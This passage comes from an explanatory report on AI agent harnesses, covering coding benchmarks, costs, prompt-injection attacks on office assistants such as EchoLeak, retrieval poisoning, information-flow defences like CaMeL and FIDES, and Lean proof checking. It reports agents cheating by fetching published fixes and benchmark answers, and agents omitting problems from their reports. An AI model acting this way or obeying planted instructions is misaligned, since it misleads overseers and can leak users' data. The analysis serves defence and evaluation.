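| Context window | Tasks solved with full printouts | Tasks solved with the three aids |
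|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The aids recovered about half of what the model had lost in the smallest window and made no difference in the largest. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from shortening, since all three aids changed together, and Lewis ran each task only once per version. Part of the gain also came from extra work, because runs with the aids kept going after the others had stopped, taking twice as many turns in the smallest window.

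A limit on reply length, set by the software that runs the model, accounts for one of the few clear differences in Liu and Han's results. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two harnesses on the 445 tasks. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Raising the limit helped somewhat, but not enough to rule out chance. OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, so the Qwen result doesn't show that it's a bad harness in general.

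Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects in their own experiment. Moving three models from a minimal harness to one with retries, self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state raised their scores by 8.5 to 13 points on 100 tasks. Within any one harness, the models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. A larger effect from the harness was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen models with similar scores and harnesses meant to differ. They also limited every run to 50 steps. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, so the limit may have cut off many runs in the minimal harness that would have succeeded with more steps.

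A team can therefore expect little difference between well-made harnesses with generous limits, but a large difference if the model keeps hitting a limit or can't use the tools properly. Reading a few dozen failed runs would probably reveal either problem sooner than checking a leaderboard.

### Differences in cost

Harnesses that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev report the largest gap. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though success rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points between harnesses.

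Goose's figure of about 28,000 tokens per solved task with Qwen 3.6 Plus is hard to believe. Goose solved 48% of the tasks and averaged 18 turns per attempt, so it would have used only about 750 tokens per turn. That is too few for a harness that sends its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn. OpenCode's count works out at about 26,000 per turn. Vats and Golev had to take Goose's total from a different field than the other harnesses' totals, and it probably leaves out much of the repeated text. In Harness-Bench, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, and Goose was slightly more expensive at the providers' prices.

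Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's token counts and a single price list per model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. For the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Each task it solved cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. Short instructions don't guarantee low costs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, because it took many more steps there than in Claude Code.

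### Will better models make harnesses unnecessary?

Some results fit the view that each new model learns to do what the previous one needed a harness for. Hu and colleagues note that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% in the more elaborate OpenHands. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, almost as high as the older model in OpenHands. OpenHands added only 5.5 points to the newer model's score, compared with 13.6 for the older one.

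The best models now do well on repair tasks with very little help. In separate tests, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its command line, and replaced the whole harness with a release from a year earlier. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one. They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model while nearly doubling token use.

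A shrinking gain in points can be misleading, because a model with a high score has little left to gain. Suppose a harness raises a weak model from 10% to 20% and a strong one from 80% to 88%. The weak model gains more points and doubles its score, but the harness removes only 11% of its failures, compared with 40% of the strong model's. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* notes that researchers can support opposite conclusions about stronger models by choosing a different measure. The Claude result holds on both measures, since OpenHands also removed a smaller share of the newer model's failures (16%) than of the older model's (29%).

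On bigger jobs the relation can reverse, with stronger models gaining more from a harness with more tools. Hu and colleagues found that on ProgramBench, only the newest models they tested consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Weaker models apparently couldn't make good use of the extra tools. For Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest, moving from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code raised the score from 42.9 to 52.3. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average, still varied by 9 points in the share of tasks it completed in full.

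*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) found no consistent relation between a model's ability and the amount of structure in the instructions that suited it. Six models each did 24 small tasks with files under three sets of instructions, for a total of 432 runs. The shortest set had two lines, the next added a four-step procedure, and the longest had six stages and explicit criteria for success.

| Model | Two lines | Four steps | Six stages |
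|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion parameters | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |

Each percentage comes from a single run of 24 tasks, so one task is worth about 4 points and many of the differences could be chance. Gemini's drop from 23 tasks to 14 is less likely to be. All its failures under the longer instructions were answers in the wrong format, which a harness could detect and ask the model to redo. Cho varied only the instructions. The models had no tools to choose from and no long history to manage, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether better models will still need a harness to help with either.

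Zhang and colleagues argue that harnesses can't, even in principle, become obsolete. A model receives only the information its harness provides and can correct a mistake only if the harness reports the result, so no improvement in the model can replace that feedback. This is true, but mini-SWE-agent already provides the feedback by returning the output of each command. The argument therefore supports having some harness but doesn't show that an elaborate one will stay worthwhile.

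The case for absorption looks strong for repairing reported faults, so a team that upgrades its model should check whether its older harness additions still help. The evidence so far favours keeping those additions when the task is to write a large program. Some parts of a harness also have purposes other than raising the score, such as blocking network access or running the tests before anyone accepts a change.

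### When wrong code passes the tests

Suppose the agent fixes the leave program by refusing everyone who joined during the current calendar year. Ana joined in September, so the new test passes. But someone who joined on 1 February finished probation in the summer and has eleven months' service by the end of the year. The program now wrongly refuses this person. The change still passes all the tests because nobody wrote one for that case.

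METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The estimate allows for variation in maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The Decoder also reports that many of the rejections were for code that didn't fix the underlying problem, not for style.

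Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, its changes pass the tests on 60, and maintainers would accept 30 of those 60. If maintainers would also reject the 40 changes that fail the tests, 70 changes are bad by their standard. The tests accept 30 of those 70, so their false acceptance rate is about 43%.

METR's agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. Today's agents may well do better, but a high score on the same tests can't show that they do.

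Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject another solution that works just as well. Models may also have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as a reason to move to SWE-bench Pro.

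An agent's own checks can miss what it left out. In one Harness-Bench task, an agent had to collect application documents from several people. One person had sent a declaration, which was still valid, and later a revised CV. The agent downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent a reminder. It then checked the files it had downloaded and found nothing wrong, because its records agreed with one another. To catch the mistake, it would have had to compare its records with the original messages.

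### Why more attempts can't make up for weak tests

If a model solves a task only some of the time, a harness can run it repeatedly until an attempt passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that there is a limit to how much this helps when some wrong code passes the tests.

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the false acceptance rate, and assume that the tests never reject right code. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted attempt is right is therefore

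p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts isn't in this formula because more attempts make a pass more likely without making a passing solution more likely to be right. With p = 30% and f = 10%, the ceiling is 0.30/0.37, or 81%. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will do better however many attempts the weaker one gets.

The ceiling is lower when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half the tasks 58% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, still averaging 30%. On the easy tasks, 93% of accepted attempts are right. On the hard ones, only 17% are, because wrong attempts have many chances to pass the tests before the model produces a right one. The table shows the results if the harness delivers the first attempt that passes.

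| Attempts allowed | Tasks with right code delivered | Tasks with wrong code delivered | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 23 points |
| 3 | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| 10 | 53% | 33% | 20 points |
| No limit | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

After the third attempt, the harness adds wrong code faster than right code. If wrong code does as much harm as right code does good, three attempts is the best limit, even if attempts are free. Better tests would help far more than extra attempts. Reducing the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 55% to 83%.

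Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real models on two sets of short programming problems. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used much larger sets of tests to find which of those were wrong. More of the weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong, and some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When a wrong solution was penalized four times as much as a right one was rewarded, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

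The models were from 2024 and the problems were much smaller than repairing a repository, but the formula applies to any model and any checker that accepts some wrong answers. Voting among attempts is hard to use as a substitute because long answers such as programs rarely match exactly.

### Cheating and unreported problems

The formula only accounts for wrong code that passes the tests by accident. But an agent can also cheat by getting its work accepted in a way the people who set the task clearly didn't intend. Tests offer little protection against this, because a cheating agent targets whatever they check.

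Some shortcuts depend on what an agent can access. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. This is reasonable at work, where a human developer would look there too, but it ruins a test of whether the model can find the fix itself. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Kapoor and colleagues also found agents searching online for a benchmark's answers instead of working on the task, which they discovered only by examining the logs.

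Even rare cheating matters on tasks that a model can barely do. Suppose an agent honestly solves a task 2% of the time and cheats 4% of the time, and its cheats always pass the tests. A harness that reruns the agent until something passes will deliver a cheat about twice as often as a real solution. To prevent this, the harness can run the final tests on a clean copy of the repository, using tests that the agent could neither read nor change. Somebody should also read the code, since even hidden tests don't cover every case.

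An agent can also mislead people by leaving something out of its report, such as a missing file that blocked part of the work. A developer who reads that the work is finished has no reason to look for the file, and the tests may pass without it.

A harness has a record of every command that failed, so it could attach a list of these failures to the final report without relying on the model's honesty. But failed commands are routine in coding, so most of them would be harmless, and a developer would still have to pick out the ones that matter.

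## An office assistant that reads hostile documents

In the earlier cases, we assumed that nobody tampers with the facts, but strangers can add to the material an office assistant reads. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's emails, stored files, chats and internal sites. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to that collection by sending a message.

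In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data through Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw in detail. The attacker only had to send one email. If Copilot later retrieved it while answering an employee's ordinary question, text in the email could make Copilot send the attacker confidential details from internal documents. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen no clear sign of a leak. Microsoft's existing filter for such emails missed this one because the text looked like normal business correspondence.

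Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside messages, and firms can reportedly stop it from using outside mail in some situations. That restriction is safer, but it keeps Copilot from answering questions about what a customer wrote.

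Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports both scores and describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, which OpenAI also fixed. The Next Web reported another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, in June 2026, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three related attack methods on 5 December.

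### Planted facts and planted instructions

An attacker who can add text to the collection can plant a false fact. Suppose an attacker adds a page to the files of Ana's firm that gives the probation period as three months, when it is really six. The assistant would read the page correctly and tell Ana that the four days of leave carry over.

An attacker can also plant an instruction, for example by writing in an email that the assistant should send Ana's payslips to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the harness joins the user's request and the retrieved text into one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which sentences to follow and which only to read.

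In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how few false passages an attacker needs. For each of three public collections, they took 100 questions, picked a wrong answer to each, and added five passages supporting each wrong answer. For example, the wrong answer to "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" could be Tim Cook. In the version of the attack shown below, the attacker couldn't see the collection or try out the search program or the model. The system retrieved five passages per question and gave them to PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

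| Passages in the collection | Right answers before the attack | Attacker's answer given after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

Five planted passages in 2.7 million is fewer than two in a million. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model read only the five retrieved passages, and on average 4.4 to 5 of those were planted.

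These results are for old models, and the settings favoured the attacker, who planted exactly as many passages as the system retrieved. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. A current model would probably be much harder to attack if it read fifty passages and its training data had covered who runs OpenAI. But no model's training data covers how long probation lasts at Ana's firm, and the true rule may appear in only one passage.

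Checking the answer against its source doesn't help here. A detector for unsupported claims would pass the answer about three months, and so would a program that matches quotations, because those words are on the planted page. A filter for planted instructions would also miss the page, since a false statement about probation contains no instruction.

A provenance check looks at where a passage came from. For instance, the harness could answer questions about leave using only pages that the HR office has approved and nobody else can edit, so an outsider's page never reaches the model. Somebody has to keep the list of approved pages up to date, and the check fails if an attacker takes over an HR account. The check also can't settle questions whose only source is an outside message. If a supplier emails new bank details, the firm has to phone the supplier on a number it already has to confirm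 them.

The harness can also require several independent sources to agree. Counting passages isn't enough, because the five passages in PoisonedRAG all agreed with one another. Requiring agreement makes an attack harder, but it works poorly on a bounded set. A well-kept handbook states each rule once, so requiring two sources would reject most right answers. Old copies can also outnumber the current one. If the files hold three old handbooks with a three-month probation and a current one with six months, the majority answer is wrong even without an attacker.

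### Relying on the model to notice

Microsoft (2025) classes defences against planted instructions as probabilistic or deterministic. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. For example, the harness can mark retrieved text with special symbols and tell the model never to obey the marked text, or a second model can screen the text for suspicious instructions. A deterministic defence rules out a particular kind of harm whatever the model does, for example by blocking a route through which data could leave.

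Model developers have also trained their models to resist planted instructions, and the models became much better at it during 2026. In Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the results depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced that figure only to 57.1%.

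If each attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once after eight attempts, not 200. Some situations must therefore have been much easier to attack than others. The average doesn't show this, and an attacker who finds an easy situation can keep using it.

In May, VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model up to then on an external test of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was good at resisting attacks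 typed directly into the chat but weaker against those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An office assistant is mainly exposed to attacks through tools and outside content.

An attacker with a 0.5% success rate can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and emails cost almost nothing to send. Even the perfect score in 129 scenarios is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%. That calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but real attackers look for ones that don't. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, makes this point about an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. Willison thinks the training is working but still advises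 against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage.

Average accuracy is an even poorer measure of this risk. Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 questions a year, and retrieval has cut its error rate from 5% to 1%. An attacker who corrupts ten answers raises the rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for any ordinary test to detect. But the attacker chooses which ten, and they could all be about which bank account to pay. Retrieval is still worth having because it prevents about 4,000 ordinary mistakes a year, but the firm can't use the remaining 1% error rate to estimate what an attack might cost.

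### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

Microsoft now advises firms to design their systems to assume that some planted instructions will get through. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by limiting what retrieved text can influence. It builds on Willison's 2023 two-model design, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise this week's emails about leave and send the summary to Ana's manager. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

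1. A planning model sees only Ana's request. It writes a short program that finds the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs that program and makes all the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The interpreter stores the summary in a variable without showing it to the planning model.
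4. The interpreter attaches a record to each stored value of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against rules that programmers have written, for example that internal documents may not go to outside addresses.

An instruction in one of the emails to send payslips to a stranger may mislead the second model, but that model can't call the email tool. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it can't add a step to carry it out. The instruction also can't change the recipient, which came from Ana's request.

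That last protection disappears if Ana asks the assistant to send a file to the address given in a supplier's email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an address taken from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label when it reaches the email tool. A rule can then block the message or require Ana to confirm the address. Without the label, the plan would run as written and send the file to the attacker.

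Microsoft researchers built a similar system called FIDES, which plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested it on 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and chat service, and planted instructions in the data the agent read. An ordinary agent carried out the attacker's task 152 times, after the researchers excluded harmless and misjudged cases. FIDES did so 21 times with its rule checks off, and never with them on.

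Adding the rule checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every genuine attack. FIDES mainly makes the agent more useful. Once an ordinary agent has read an untrusted email, the rules must restrict everything it does afterwards, since the email might have influenced it. FIDES keeps such text out of the planning model's context, so the agent can keep working. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. Hiding the text makes the work harder, and with the checks off FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent.

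The result depends on the labels as well as the rules. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels were bound to cover every attack in it. A real firm has to decide in advance which sources to distrust. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature for software developers in May 2026. The software treats any source as trusted if the developer forgets to label it, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), so a single forgotten label could let an attack through without any warning.

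Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some useful requests. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this kind of design can't handle a task whose steps are in the untrusted text, such as "do whatever the client asks in this email". FIDES partly solves this by letting the planning model learn only the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A planted instruction could still change the answer from no to yes and put a bogus meeting in Ana's calendar, but it couldn't make the assistant do anything else.

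When a rule blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it. Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of these requests, much as lawyers get tired of checking citations that are almost always real.

These designs protect the assistant's actions much better than its answers. The model that summarises Ana's emails can still follow an instruction to leave something out, so the plan can run exactly as intended and still send the manager a misleading summary. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a real flaw with a similar effect. Hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the same text into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. Microsoft had tried twice to fix it. Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for such cases, requiring the content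 of a message to come from trusted sources too, but an assistant following that rule couldn't send anyone a summary of outside mail.

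## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so a proof that passes can be trusted even if a careless model or a hostile stranger wrote it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics, usually by computer because there are so many steps. In 2026, language models made such proofs far quicker to write. Most of the new ones are in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created.

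### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. Ana's case makes a short example, with P for "Ana is on probation", C for "Ana may carry leave over" and m for Ana's months of service:

```
theorem ana (P C : Prop) (m : Nat)
    (probation : m < 6 → P)
    (no_carry : P → ¬C)
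    (service : m < 6) : ¬C :=
  no_carry (probation service)
```

The three named lines are assumptions, the claim ¬C comes after the last single colon, and the final line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A comparatively small program called the kernel checks that each function receives what it needs:

1. The function `probation` needs a proof that m is below 6, and `service` is one. The result is a proof of P.
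2. The function `no_carry` needs a proof of P and now has one. The result is a proof of ¬C.
3. The theorem claims ¬C, so the kernel accepts it.

If the last line were `no_carry service`, the kernel would reject it, because a proof that m is below 6 isn't a proof of P.

The kernel can also calculate. The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is just the word `rfl`, which the kernel accepts if both sides are the same after it unfolds the definitions. Lean defines addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1, so 2 + 2 becomes (2 + 1) + 1, which is 4. The proof of a famous theorem is the same kind of object but far larger.

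In *Lecture 14*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and say it suits AI well. The formula for repeated attempts at coding tasks explains why. If one in a million of a model's attempts is right and the checker passes 10% of the wrong ones, only about one in 100,000 accepted attempts is right. If the checker instead passes one in a billion wrong attempts, 99.9% of the accepted ones are right. A model can therefore make any number of guesses, provided the checker is good enough.

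Four things still have to be right:

| What people rely on | How it can fail | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A bug lets a false step through | Run other kernels on the same proof |
| The axioms | The proof assumes something it shouldn't | Have Lean list every axiom used |
| The definitions | A term doesn't mean what readers think | Read them, or use a library that experts have reviewed |
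| The statement | The theorem is weaker than intended, or a different one | Read it and compare it with the original |

Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. Anyone can add more axioms. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) openly adds one that proves any statement, in order to leave out proofs. Lean's list of axioms would show it immediately.

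### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean or mathematics that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

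Some earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic got further by switching to Prove2Me, a platform whose builders include two researchers from DAPLab, a Columbia University group (DAPLab, 2026). The platform stores each theorem's statement separately and records which other theorems its proof relies on, so many agents can work at once.

The finished proof relies on 29,511 theorems. Without checking, an author who got each one right 99.99% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. The kernel keeps errors from accumulating by rejecting each bad proof when an agent submits it.

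The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by working out a case that the first had only argued about. The lemma couldn't have ended up in the finished proof, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. The reviews mainly kept the agents from wasting time trying to prove false statements.

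Prove2Me had checked each theorem on the assumption that the theorems below it were true. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project. The build would have failed if the proof had used any axiom beyond the standard three. Next they ran a program called comparator. According to Lean's official guidance, a person puts the intended statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement and runs it through the kernel again. The trusted file imported only Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review. Finally, a second kernel called nanoda, written separately in another language, accepted the whole proof.

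Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code too. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also checked it for cheating. An agent flagged every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and Buzzard found that the roughly 100 flagged lines just defined a harmless shortcut.

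The final theorem's statement was the easy part to check, because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Many of the intermediate theorems are narrower than their famous names suggest, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results. Their narrower scope doesn't weaken the final theorem.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group, including several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long.

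Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. People did more in this project than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the plan they gave the agents at the start.

The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026) traces this error to a 1986 argument by Walter that relied on a false claim, to which the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with the experts Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the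 gap. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) points out that the original theorem is true.

A solver that applies a staff handbook can't detect that the handbook is out of date. Lean exposed the faulty source in this case because a formal proof has to derive any published result it uses from the axioms, rather than just cite it.

The statement is much harder to check than Fermat's. In the Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard says that the statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups. These definitions are in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

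This makes sense for one kind of mistake. If the agents had defined the largest sporadic group, the Monster, slightly wrongly, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a proof doesn't rule out a list that includes too much. If one of the definitions were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be true but worthless. Its proof would also need far fewer than 43 million lines, but a definition that was only a little too loose would be harder to spot.

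*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) offers a way to test some of the definitions. It builds 15 of the sporadic groups separately and proves how many elements each has. If someone proved that Axiom's versions match these, any mistake in one would also have to be in the other.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, for some fixed δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. 3-SAT is a simple form of the satisfiability problems that solvers handle. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal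 Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input.

Any Lean version of this result needs a definition of a computing step. If the definition allowed one step to do unlimited work, a fast algorithm would exist trivially, and the proof would be correct but useless, so somebody has to read that definition. The simpler proofs are good evidence that the result itself is right, because mathematicians can follow them without relying on the Lean definitions.

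### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Loreaux and Ballard (2023) joked about a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Loreaux's version, a line hidden in the project redefines every power as 1, reducing the theorem to the claim that 1 + 1 isn't 1. Rute (2025) describes a similar trick in *A better Lean checker*, where addition is secretly redefined as multiplication, so Lean accepts "1 + 0 = 0" and the list of axioms looks normal. Comparator is designed to catch such redefinitions by comparing the statement with one in a trusted file that uses the ordinary definitions. It can't catch mistakes in the trusted file's own definitions.

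A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Suppose someone adds the assumption ¬P, that Ana isn't on probation, to the theorem above. The other assumptions imply P, so the assumptions now contradict one another, and Lean will accept both a proof that Ana may carry the leave over and a proof that she may not. Amazon's system for company rules checks for such contradictions, but Lean's kernel doesn't. A good test is to prove that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions.

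Other mistakes are harmless because they make the statement false, so no proof of it will compile. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The third danger is a theorem that is true and useful but weaker than claimed. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 came with Lean code. For around 38 of those, or 13%, the code contains no statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so the 13% measures how often the code was incomplete, not how often a translation was wrong.

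*The Footprint Moved*, an audit that the small website Artificial Wasteland ran on its own work, found a similar problem. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but thirteen statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often models mistranslate research mathematics. There are better measurements for simpler text, for example from Singh and colleagues' tests of logic translations. To get a comparable figure for mathematics, experts would have to read a random sample of statements and everything those statements depend on.

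Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, which Quanta Magazine reports came from 10,000 agents. Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean argument doesn't correspond to the written one. A model translating a flawed proof into Lean can repair it or take another route without any indication, because Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse a step from it can't rely on the Lean check to confirm that its steps are correct.

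They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that this task is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem computers can't solve. This worst-case result rules out a perfect general translator, but it doesn't establish how often a good one fails, and a mathematician can still check a particular statement by reading it.

For this reason, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn against doing it as quickly as possible, because they expect a rushed job to do lasting damage. But careful review is slow, and Mathlib had about 3,000 proposed changes open when Anthropic published the Fermat proof.

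### Bugs in the checkers

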